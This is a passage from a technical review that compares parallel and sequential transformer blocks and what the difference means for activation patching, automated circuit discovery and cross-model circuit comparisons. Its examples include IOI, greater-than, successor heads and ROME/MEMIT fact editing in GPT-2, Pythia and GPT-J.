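Other researchers have made finished models faster by running whole blocks side by side. Readers sometimes take their results as evidence about parallel blocks, but the connections they remove are different. Two sequential blocks in a row contain four sublayers and six connections between them:

| Connection | Parallel blocks | Ladder | Two blocks side by side |
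|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 → MLP 1 | cut | cut | kept |
| MLP 1 → attention 2 | kept | cut | cut |
| Attention 1 → attention 2 | kept | kept | cut |
| Attention 1 → MLP 2 | kept | kept | cut |
| MLP 1 → MLP 2 | kept | kept | cut |
| Attention 2 → MLP 2 | cut | cut | kept |

In a pair of blocks, running attention and the MLP in parallel within each block removes the two connections from attention to MLP. Running the two blocks side by side removes the four connections between them, so the two changes don't remove any of the same connections.

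Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, ran neighbouring blocks of Llama 2 7B side by side without retraining. Both blocks read the same x, and each kept its own within-block step:

y = x + A₁(x) + F₁(x + A₁(x)) + A₂(x) + F₂(x + A₂(x))

Running blocks in parallel pairs from the 4th to the 29th cut the model's depth from 32 blocks to 19 and raised its perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. Running the 17th to the 27th blocks all in parallel raised it from 6.2 to 9.3. Shuffling the order of blocks 15 to 25 had a similar effect, which suggests that many middle blocks work at the same level of abstraction.

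Running the pairs side by side raised the loss by 0.38, while cutting the within-block step in the same model raised it by 4.8. This suggests that Llama 2 relies more on the step inside a block than on the connections between neighbouring blocks. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the texts were different and Kim and colleagues cut the step in every block. Calvo González and colleagues left the first and last few blocks unchanged, having found that even reordering those does serious damage. A fair test would cut the step only in blocks 4 to 29.

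The version that Calvo González and colleagues built for speed differs slightly from the formula. It adds the two blocks' attention outputs together before either MLP runs, so each MLP can read both, which restores one of the four missing connections. Even in this faster design, each MLP runs only after its own block's attention.

Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*, worked with models from which an automated search had removed many attention sublayers, leaving long runs of MLPs with no attention between them. If the MLPs' effects on each other are ignored, all the MLPs in a run can be given the same input and merged into one very wide MLP. In a 49-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 70B, they merged 26 MLPs into two. Without retraining, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only from 80.73 to 79.98. A conversation-quality score fell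 further, from 8.87 to 8.25 out of ten.

They then tried whole blocks, with attention included, in groups of four:

| Groups of four running side by side | Blocks affected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.73 |
| 1 | 4 | 80.51 |
| 2 | 8 | 80.04 |
| 3 | 12 | 77.86 |
| 4 | 16 | 56.12 |

Whole blocks were much harder to run in parallel than MLPs alone. Attention is a plausible reason, since it moves information that later sublayers may need immediately. But the MLPs that Bercovich and colleagues merged were in parts of the network where attention had proved dispensable in the search, so those parts may be easier to change. They also chose the groups in order, starting with those whose blocks depended on one another least, so some decline is to be expected with each additional group.

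The results differ again when models are trained from scratch. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Branch Transformer*, split the middle of a network into two branches of sequential blocks, which run side by side and then merge. They trained models with 0.8 to 2.1 billion parameters, keeping the number of blocks and the training data the same. With about a third of the blocks in branches, the loss was 0.025 to 0.031 lower than in a model with a single stack. At one size, with half the blocks in branches, they replaced the learned matrix that merges the branches with a plain sum, which kept about half of the gain.

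Models trained with fewer connections between blocks can do slightly better than ordinary ones, whereas cutting such connections in a trained model usually makes it worse. Similarly, models trained without the step from attention to MLP within a block do only slightly worse, while models that lose it after training do far worse. The damage from cutting a connection in a trained model is a poor guide to whether another model of the same size could have learned to work without it.

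### Is attention's output too small to matter?

The usual explanation for why parallel models perform well is that attention adds little to the residual stream in any one block. If the attention output a is small relative to the stream x, MLP(LN(x + a)) should be close to MLP(LN(x)), and it would hardly matter which one the model computes.

One of Sonkar and Baraniuk's two assumptions about the parallel design is that attention adds little to the residual stream within a block. They found that in every layer of RoBERTa-large, attention's output was much shorter than the vector it was added to. But RoBERTa normalises the stream after each sublayer, while in Pythia and GPT-2 the stream keeps growing. The ratio could be quite different in those models, especially in the first blocks, before the stream has grown. Sonkar and Baraniuk also count the success of the parallel design as evidence for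 the assumption, but a parallel model could succeed just as well because it had learned another way to do what the step does.

Kim and colleagues used a less direct measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors arrange a batch of inputs in the same pattern. In Llama 2 7B, the average score was 0.60 between the attention outputs of neighbouring blocks and 0.98 between the inputs to their MLPs. Kim and colleagues infer that one attention output changes the MLP's input very little. But they compared the MLP inputs of neighbouring blocks, rather than one block's MLP input with and without attention. When they cut the step in this same model, its perplexity rose to 892, so a score of 0.98 is compatible with heavy reliance on the step.

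A short calculation shows how. Suppose that a is a tenth as long as x and at right angles to it. Adding a turns the stream by less than six degrees, and the cosine similarity between x and x + a is 0.995. Now take one hidden unit of the MLP, with input weights w, in a stream of width 768. If w has no particular relation to x, the typical size of w·x is

|w||x| / √768 ≈ 0.036 |w||x|

If w points in the same direction as a, then

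w·a = 0.1 |w||x|

which is almost three times as large. Layer norm rescales both by the same factor, so the ratio survives. The unit responds mainly to attention, although attention has barely moved the stream as a whole. Most units will have weights that point elsewhere, and for them the change really is negligible. An average over all the units would suggest that the step does nothing, while a few of them carry out a task that depends on it.

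Results on particular tasks fit this account. Zhang and colleagues rewired the upper half of Llama 3.1 8B as a Ladder model. Before any retraining, its score fell from 68.14 to 63.19 on MMLU and from 80.04 to 77.70 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 84.99 to 10.54. The Ladder wiring also removes the connection from each MLP to the next attention sublayer, so the within-block step may not be responsible for all of these drops. GSM8K also requires the model to write out a solution, where one early mistake can ruin the rest, while the other two tests only ask it to choose an answer. Still, the multiple-choice scores alone would have made the change look minor.

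*FFN Fusion* offers the best evidence for the small-output explanation, but it concerns MLPs. In the regions where merging worked, each block's contribution was small relative to the residual stream and nearly orthogonal to it. Reversing the order of the MLPs gave almost the same scores as merging them, as one would expect if none of them changes the next one's input much. Removing MLPs from those regions did much more damage than merging them, so their outputs matter to the final result even though they have little effect on the neighbouring MLPs.

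Parallel models probably reach nearly the same loss more because training works around the missing step from attention to the MLP in the same block than because the step has no effect. The second explanation seems at best incomplete. If MLP(LN(x + a)) were close to MLP(LN(x)) throughout Llama 2, swapping one for the other should have done little harm. However, small errors in 32 blocks could add up, and the step may be negligible in many middle blocks and essential in a few others.

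### Why equal loss does not mean equal circuits

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a test set, and most of them don't require any particular circuit. Suppose a parallel model predicts 999 of every thousand tokens exactly as well as a sequential model, but its loss on the remaining one is higher by 3. Its average loss is then 0.003 higher, which equals the difference between the two models that Kim and colleagues trained at 774 million parameters. If those rare tokens all required the same skill, the parallel model could lack that skill almost entirely.

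The sequential and parallel models differed more on specific tests than in perplexity. Over eight language-understanding tasks, the sequential model averaged 48.5 and the parallel one 45.9. Some of those tasks have only about a hundred questions, so a difference of a few points may be chance, and the parallel model was ahead on two of the eight. Among the larger tests, the parallel model fell furthest behind on ReCoRD, where a model fills in a missing name after reading a news article. It scored 48.6, and the sequential model scored 57.4. Copying a name from earlier in a text relies heavily on attention, but the scores don't identify which component failed. There were also no repeated runs, so the difference may not be due to how the blocks are arranged.

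Two models could make the same predictions, and so score equally on every test, but have different edges in their circuits. One can use an extra head in place of the within-block step from attention to MLP, as in the constructions for Markov chains, while the other uses an MLP one block later.

After Zhang and colleagues trained their half-converted Llama model on 3 billion tokens of instructions and answers, its GSM8K score rose from 10.54 to 86.81, slightly above the original model's. Some of the improvement may come from the new data, since the original model did not receive the same training. The recovered score also doesn't show whether the old circuits moved to the remaining connections or the model learned new circuits.

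Sequential and parallel models certainly differ in their use of the within-block step, though. A sequential model of the Llama type fails badly without it, while a parallel model of similar quality never had it. So whatever the sequential model's MLPs do with their own block's attention output, the parallel model either does in a different place or way, or doesn't do at all.

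## Patching and automated circuit search in a parallel model

Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. It works in both parallel and sequential models, but the change spreads differently through their blocks. Automated circuit search programs patch thousands of edges, or estimate the effect of patching them, so they need a correct list of which components read from which. This list has to match the model, because one written for GPT-2's sequential blocks is wrong for Pythia's parallel ones.

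### Patching one head

The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should end with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer becomes "John". *Attribution patching: activation patching at industrial scale* works through an example of this kind and measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To test one head, a researcher runs the model three times:

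1. The clean run uses the first prompt and records every component's output.
2. The corrupted run uses the second prompt and records the outputs again.
3. The patched run uses the first prompt, but replaces the head's output with the one from the corrupted run. Everything after the head runs as usual.

If the logit difference falls in the patched run, the head's normal output was helping. Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether the head's output is enough to restore the right answer.

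Suppose the head is in block 10 and the patch changes its output by Δ. In a sequential model, the MLP in block 10 now reads x + a + Δ instead of x + a, where a is the block's original attention output. Its own output changes in response, so the stream leaving the block changes by

Δ + MLP(LN(x + a + Δ)) − MLP(LN(x + a))

In a parallel model, the MLP in block 10 still reads x, which the patch doesn't change. The stream leaving the block changes by exactly Δ, and the first components that can respond are the heads and the MLP in block 11. Patching a head in Pythia is therefore the same as adding Δ to the stream right after that head's block. Patching two heads in the same block adds the sum of their changes. In a sequential block, the MLP also responds to both changes together, and that response can differ from the sum of its responses to each one alone.

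The measured effect of a patch includes all its downstream effects. A head in GPT-2 may look important because the MLP in its own block builds on its output, or unimportant because that MLP cancels it. Edge patching can separate these cases by changing the head's contribution to the input of only one chosen component. In GPT-2, patching the edge from a head in block 10 to the MLP in block 10 tests the within-block step directly. Pythia has no such edge, and the closest available test is to patch the edge from the head to the MLP in block 11.

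### No patching point between attention and the MLP

Researchers also patch the whole residual stream at one token position to find where in the network the important information is. *Attribution patching* does this at the start of each layer. Parallel and sequential blocks both have this point, but a sequential block has a second one, after attention writes to the stream and before the MLP reads it.

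A parallel block has no residual stream state between attention and the MLP to patch. A researcher can still add attention's output a to the block's input x and, for example, multiply the sum by the unembedding to see which tokens score highest. But no component takes this sum as input, so replacing it would change nothing. A researcher can instead patch attention's output alone or the residual stream at the start of the next block, which also includes the MLP's output.

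TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use to read and change activations, calls the point between the attention and MLP sublayers `hook_resid_mid` and omits it for parallel models. The documentation for its *block module* describes a separate class, `ParallelBlockBridge`, for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere's models, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon. The older interface omitted the same point when the `parallel_attn_mlp` setting was on. This setting is off by default in *HookedTransformerConfig.py*, so anyone who writes a configuration for a parallel model by hand has to turn it on.

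The library's general guide to patching points, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, lists `hook_resid_mid` without mentioning the exception for parallel models. It also gives `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the current name for both the attention output (a) and the stream after attention (x + a). These vectors are different, so it helps to check which one the library returns before patching it. In Pythia, only a makes sense.

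### How automated searches build their graph

An automated search starts with a list of senders (the embedding, heads and MLPs) and receivers (the heads, MLPs and logits). Each receiver's input is the sum of the outputs of all the senders before it, so the program can treat each term in the sum as a separate edge. The order of senders and receivers must follow the model's actual computation, so a head comes before the MLP of its own block only in a sequential model.

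ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with all the edges and works backwards from the output. It replaces one edge's value with its value from the corrupted run and uses KL divergence to measure how far the new predictions are from the original ones. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge. It then tests the next edge with the earlier removals still in place, so the order of the tests can affect the result.

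Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the score is

score(u → v) = (ũ − u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where u and ũ are the sender's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and L is the measure of performance. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several inputs between the clean and corrupted ones, because the gradient at a single point can be zero even when a larger change would have an effect.

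*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* takes a third approach, learning a mask for every edge by gradient descent. To do this, it stores the output of each earlier component separately instead of adding them all into one stream, and builds each receiver's input from the stored outputs.

All three methods need the right list of edges, because a program can add a head's output to the input of any MLP without causing an error.

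### What a sequential graph does to Pythia

If a program uses a sequential graph on Pythia, the result depends on how it applies a patch. Some programs rebuild each receiver's input by adding up the outputs of the listed senders. With a sequential graph, the MLP then reads x + a instead of x, so the program runs Pythia's weights with the sequential formula. Kim and colleagues tried the opposite, running Llama 2 7B's weights with the parallel formula, and it ruined the model.

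Other programs start with the input the model computes and add only the differences caused by patched edges. They run the unpatched model correctly, and the error appears only when they patch one of the edges that don't exist.

A single hidden unit is enough to show both errors. Suppose it computes ReLU(x − 0.5) in a parallel block, with x = 1. A head in the same block has an output of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

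| | Edge from the head kept | Edge from the head patched |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program that rebuilds the input | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Program that adds differences | 0.5 | 0 |

In the actual model, the head has no effect on the unit. The first program gives the wrong value before any patching. The second gives the wrong value when it patches the edge, because it subtracts something from the unit's input that was never there. If later components depend on the unit, patching the edge would make the predictions worse, so ACDC would keep the edge in the circuit.

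EAP produces a similar error without intervening on the model. The head's output changes by −1 between the two runs, and the gradient at the unit's input is usually nonzero, so their product is usually nonzero too. The false edge therefore gets a score, which may be among the highest.

### Checking the graph

The basic check is to keep every edge and compare the graph's output with the model's. The two should agree on every prompt, up to rounding. If they don't, any circuit the program finds belongs to a different function from the model's. This check catches false edges in programs that rebuild inputs, but programs that add differences can pass it with false edges because nothing has been patched yet.

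A second check is to count the edges or, better, to look for any that run from a head to the MLP in the same block. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,467 edges for Pythia-160M. A parallel graph in which each head has one input would have exactly that many, and a sequential graph of the same size would have 144 more. The paper's counts for the other four models also fit the parallel layout.

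For EAP there is an additional check. A head's output enters the inputs of all its receivers by simple addition, so the chain rule gives

Σᵥ score(u → v) = (ũ − u) · ∂L/∂u

where the sum runs over all the receivers that really read u. The right-hand side uses the gradient at the head's own output, which a program can compute without any list of edges. If the graph contains a false edge with a nonzero score, the two sides generally won't match.

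Bayat Makou and colleagues explain in an appendix that their graph has to follow Pythia's layout because attention and the MLP in the same layer can't interact directly. They first tried the original ACDC code, which produced "metric collapse" on Pythia. They don't give a cause. A sequential graph could produce such a failure, but so could other problems, and they separately mention numerical discrepancies when running Pythia at reduced precision. They switched to AutoCircuit, a library for fast edge patching introduced in *How to do patching fast*. It handles parallel blocks through a flag also called `parallel_attn_mlp`.

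Their formula for Pythia's blocks has one layer norm instead of two, which makes no difference here because they fold the norms' scales and offsets into the weights. Other libraries have functions that build the parallel layout, such as Penzai's *build_gpt_neox_block*.

### Circuits made of features

Some researchers build circuits from units smaller than heads and MLPs, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Features are often easier to interpret than whole components. In a feature circuit for Pythia, no edge can run from a feature of attention's output to a feature of the MLP's output in the same block.

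Some ways of computing edges automatically leave out those from attention to the MLP in the same block. If a program differentiates the MLP feature with respect to attention's output, using the model's own computation, the derivative is exactly zero. But a program that multiplies the attention feature by the gradient at the MLP's input has the same problem as EAP, and so does one that multiplies the two features' weights together, so both have to exclude same-block pairs explicitly.

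A transcoder is a network with sparse features that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. For Pythia, it should be trained on x rather than x + a, which is the right input for GPT-2. A Pythia transcoder trained on x + a would receive information that the MLP never had. It might still predict the MLP's output well, since a often correlates with information that can be computed from x. Its features could then wrongly suggest that the MLP responds to attention in its own block.

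### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Even with a correct graph, a search may not find the same circuit each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Each sequence contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, so the correct next word was the target. The researchers made the corrupted version by replacing the repeated words with different random ones.

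Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data. They used four sets of words, ranging from rare to very common, and a mixed set as a control. For each model and set, they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* had argued that ACDC couldn't scale to models with billions of parameters or to more than a few hundred examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues did run it on models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, but with only 96 and 64 examples per search.

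In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to almost zero in all five models. Every circuit also did better than 100 random edge sets of the same size.

The edges themselves varied a great deal. The table gives the overlap between pairs of circuits, meaning the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

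| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band. This difference was statistically reliable in every model, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were also bigger. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that Pythia copies rare and common words in different ways.

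### Different edges, same computation

To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, whereas edges specialised for rare words should mainly have improved accuracy on rare words.

The edges shared by all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. When Bayat Makou and colleagues included every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model larger than Pythia-70M. The edges shared by all five included most of the usual copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads supply information to induction heads.

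They also tested the models without relying on the circuits, by patching the residual stream at the final position from a sequence in one band into a sequence from another. At the best layer, the output followed the sequence the patch came from at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and the rate was almost the same when both sequences came from the same band. The parallel layout poses no problem here because the patch is applied between blocks.

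A control experiment showed that their procedure could detect separate mechanisms when a model had them. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on a cue at the start. In six models, they first confirmed by ablation that the rules used different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. A second set of 75 Pythia circuits, for choosing between "is" and "are", gave results much like those for copying.

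Edges specific to one band still helped that band slightly more than they helped the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. However, zero ablation also reduced accuracy to nearly zero in the three largest models, which left little room for any advantage to show. The search also treated each edge the same way at all token positions, so it could have missed circuits that use the same edges at different positions.

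The choice of search method mattered much more than the choice of words. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG circuits were 15% accurate in Pythia-160M and 2% accurate in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 92% and 88% for ACDC. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover at least half of the full model's accuracy.

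All five models are parallel, so the experiment can't show what the layout does to a circuit. It does show how much circuits can differ when the layout and even the weights are the same. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches on the same band. If a single search finds an edge from a head to the MLP one block later, that is weak evidence that the edge replaces the within-block step in Pythia, because the next search might not find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find.

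### Testing edges rather than components

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide which edges it needs. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so information can travel along edges the search rejected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges shared by all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of these edges by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B and by 22 points in Pythia-70M. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect if the test restores its missing edges.

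The difference between source-level and edge-level evaluation is especially important for studying the step from attention to the MLP within a block, which GPT-2 has and Pythia lacks. Suppose a search in GPT-2 selects a head's edge to a later head but rejects its edge to the MLP in the same block. If that MLP is also in the circuit, source-level evaluation restores the rejected edge, and the circuit may depend on it. Only edge-level evaluation can show whether the circuit would work without that edge.

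## Which circuits appear in both kinds of model

A GPT-2 circuit made only of attention heads should keep its form in Pythia and GPT-J, because heads connect to one another across blocks in both sequential and parallel designs. The same holds for a head that reads the output of an earlier MLP. If an MLP reads the output of a head, both components can keep their roles, but in a parallel model the MLP has to be at least one block after the head.

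The distance between the two can be written as

gap = block of the MLP − block of the head

In a sequential model, an MLP can read the output of a head in the same block, so the gap between them can be zero blocks. In a parallel model the gap is always at least one. The architecture guarantees this, so finding a gap of one in Pythia confirms nothing. We don't know in advance how a parallel model does a job for which a sequential model would use a gap of zero. The MLP could be a block later, the head could be a block earlier, or another component could do the job. If the gap in GPT-2 is already one or more, the circuit could appear in Pythia unchanged.

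Two models can have "the same circuit" in three senses. They share a function if both can complete the task, component roles if, for example, both have a head that copies a name, and wiring if the components with those roles also connect in the same way. The block design restricts only the wiring, which is the hardest of the three to establish. Most published comparisons are about function and roles.

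### Finding the indirect object

An induction head and its helper are the simplest case, and need two blocks in either design. Indirect object identification (IOI), which means ending a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", needs a longer chain of heads. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
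2. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass this information to the end of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads use it to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and copy the name to the output.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the longest chain has four heads: previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover. This chain needs four blocks in either design, and GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12.

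Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for this circuit in Pythia in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies of each model that Pythia's developers saved during training. The tasks were IOI, completing a range of years, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. For each task, they scored edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then checked what the heads in the IOI circuit do by using path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes.

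| Head type | GPT-2 small | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Present | Present |
| Duplicate-token | Present | Absent from the circuit at 160M, present in larger models |
| S-inhibition | Present | Present |
| Name-mover | Present | Present |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the correct name | Lowers the wrong name |

Most of the roles match, as predicted. The duplicate-token heads are missing, but this can't be a general effect of parallel blocks, because larger Pythia models have the same blocks and use such heads. A small model may manage with induction heads alone, since they can also detect that a name has occurred before.

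The difference in copy suppression is harder to explain. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression heads lower the score of "Mary", the name the model is about to repeat, which hurts performance. In Pythia, both names already have high scores when these heads run, and they mostly lower the score of "John", which has occurred more often. The heads may be doing the same thing in both models but with different input. Earlier MLPs help produce that input, so the block design could affect the heads indirectly, but so could any other difference between the models.

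Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step of the IOI circuit depends on heads of the expected type. For the final step, they divided the direct effect of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads by the direct effect of all heads. This score was above 70%, and the scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%. The results were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

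These scores reveal little about MLPs because they compare heads only with other heads. Two models could have equal scores even if MLPs did half of the computation in one and none in the other. The patching method also hides some of what MLPs contribute, because when Tigges and colleagues change one head, they hold the other heads at their original outputs but let the MLPs respond. A change in an S-inhibition head can therefore reach a name-mover directly or through an MLP between them. In GPT-2, that MLP could be in the S-inhibition head's own block, but in Pythia it could not. The two circuits can look the same when drawn as heads and arrows, even if an arrow in GPT-2's circuit includes a step through that MLP.

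### Roles that move during training

Even within one model, a role can move from one head to another during training. In Pythia-160M, a head in the fifth block started working as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, so the IOI circuit's scores stayed steady. The model's main successor head, which makes the next item in a sequence a more likely prediction, was in the sixth block for most of training. It lost this behaviour towards the end, while a head in the last block gained it.

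A role can therefore move by six blocks in a model whose architecture never changes, so a one-block difference in its position between two models could easily have nothing to do with parallel blocks.

Larger models make the comparison harder still, because several heads often share a role. Tigges and colleagues found that the number of components in a circuit increased with model size, with correlations from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for ranges of years. If five heads in five blocks all copy the same name, the number of blocks between a head and the MLP that reads its output has no single value.

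### Successor heads

Successor heads provide evidence from more model families. Gould and colleagues found them in Pythia, which has parallel blocks, and in GPT-2 and Llama-2, which have sequential blocks. They tested the weights on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters, and counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the correct next item for more than half of the items.

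A successor head sits in a later block than the first MLP, whose output it reads, so the circuit needs two blocks in both parallel and sequential models. The parallel design should therefore not push the circuit to a later block, and its presence in all three families is consistent with this.

The models also appear to represent position in a sequence similarly. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the last digit of a number from the first MLP's output. Without further training, the classifier gave the correct position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 items from other sequences, such as months and letters. Gould and colleagues report similar last-digit features in the other model families.

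This is good evidence for a shared role, but the test covers only what the head does with a single item, not how it finds that item in a text or what else it does. On ordinary text, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B also helped complete acronyms, such as "MT" for "Microsoft Test Manager". On the prompts where the head was useful, counting up accounted for only 38% of the reduction in loss. A successor head in GPT-2 could pass the same test and have quite different secondary uses.

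### Years greater than the start year

The prediction is stricter for circuits in which MLPs read the output of attention heads. Studies of year ranges, factual recall, arithmetic and grammatical number include both kinds of model, but none of those discussed here compares how many layers separate a head from the MLP that reads it in the two designs. Their published layer numbers allow only an indirect check of the prediction.

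The most detailed of these circuits completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied it in GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). Across 10,000 such sentences, the model gave valid end years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than it gave invalid ones.

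To find the circuit, they made a second version of each sentence in which the start year ended in "01". A component that gets its input from that version acts as if nearly every year were valid, so the model makes more mistakes if that component matters. They began with the components that affect the logits directly and worked backwards.

The important heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then use it to raise the scores of later years. Layers 9 and 10 most clearly separate valid years from invalid ones, while layer 11 mainly raises the first 50 or so years after the start. When only this circuit received the real sentence and everything else received the "01" version, the difference in probability was still 72.7 points. When Hanna and colleagues swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −36.6 points.

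They number layers from zero, so layer 11 is the last of the 12. Their search found seven heads that supply the MLPs in layers 8 and 9:

| Heads | MLP that reads them | Gap | Possible in a parallel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 9 | 0 | No |
| Layer 8, heads 8 and 11 | Layer 8 | 0 | No |
| Layer 7, head 10 | Layer 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Layer 6, head 9 | Layer 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Layer 5, heads 1 and 5 | Layer 8 | 3 | Yes |

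Three of the seven connections are within a single block. In a parallel model with 12 blocks, the MLPs couldn't all be one layer later, because the circuit already extends to the last layer. A head in layer 8 followed by the MLPs in layers 8, 9, 10 and 11 makes a chain of five sublayers. That chain needs four sequential blocks or five parallel ones, and layers 8 to 11 are only four blocks.

The parallel model could instead copy the year earlier, since the start year is in the text from the beginning and four of the seven heads already copy it from earlier layers. The heads would then be one block earlier, rather than the MLPs one block later. The model could also do without one of the four MLPs, though its range of end years might then be less realistic.

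GPT-2's circuit also has a route that a parallel model could use unchanged. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) analysed the same task with transcoders. Features of the layer 10 MLP that were important for the answer got their input largely through head 1 in layer 9, from features of the first MLP that represent two-digit numbers. This head therefore supplies the MLP in the next block as well as the one in its own. Since GPT-2 also has a connection from a head to an MLP one block later, finding one doesn't indicate that a model is parallel.

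Pythia can also complete year ranges. Tigges and colleagues found that every Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters learned the task at roughly the same rate. They linked this ability to induction heads and successor heads, but left MLPs out of their comparison because researchers understand little about what MLPs do across tasks. No one has reported which layers' MLPs read the year in Pythia.

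Gould and colleagues found that the successor head in Pythia-1.4B favours larger numbers in general, as well as the next number. Given "first", for example, it raises "third" and "fourth" more than a head that only counted up by one would. Such a head could attend to the start year and raise later years directly, with no MLP after it. If Pythia relies more on such heads than GPT-2 does, its circuit could avoid the within-block step instead of delaying it. Testing this would mean tracing Pythia's MLPs as Hanna and colleagues traced GPT-2's.

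### Recalling facts

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to combine the tokens of the name, retrieve a fact about it and bring the answer to the end of the sentence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do this in a similar way. MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then extract the part that completes the sentence.

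The roles are therefore the same in sequential and parallel models. The shortest chain is a head that gathers the name, an MLP that retrieves facts about it and a head that copies the answer. This chain needs two sequential blocks or three parallel ones. Both models have far more, with 48 in GPT-2 XL, which is sequential, and 28 in GPT-J, which is parallel.

Methods for editing facts show the difference in wiring more explicitly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats an MLP's output matrix as a memory. The activity of the hidden units when the model reads a subject is the key, and the MLP's output is the value stored under it. To change a fact, ROME adjusts the matrix so that the same key produces a new value. For GPT-2 XL, with f as the MLP's nonlinear function, the key is

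k = f(W_in LN(x + a))

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends the method to thousands of facts and several layers at once. Its description of the model, which fits GPT-J, leaves out a:

k = f(W_in LN(x))

In GPT-2 XL, the key for "Space Needle" can include information that a head in the same block copied from "Space". In GPT-J, that information must come from an earlier block. The edit works the same way in both models because it uses whatever key the hidden units produce. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP stores something usable about the subject, but not which heads supplied the MLP's input.

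There is no sign of a delay in the layer numbers. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the model's internal state at the subject's last token had the largest effect around layer 15, about a third of the way through the network. MEMIT edits GPT-J in layers 3 to 8, roughly a tenth to a third of the way through. If anything, the relevant MLPs come earlier in the parallel model, relative to its depth. But this compares the layer with the largest effect in one experiment with the layers chosen for editing in another, and a delay of one block in 28 would be too small to notice.

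### Arithmetic

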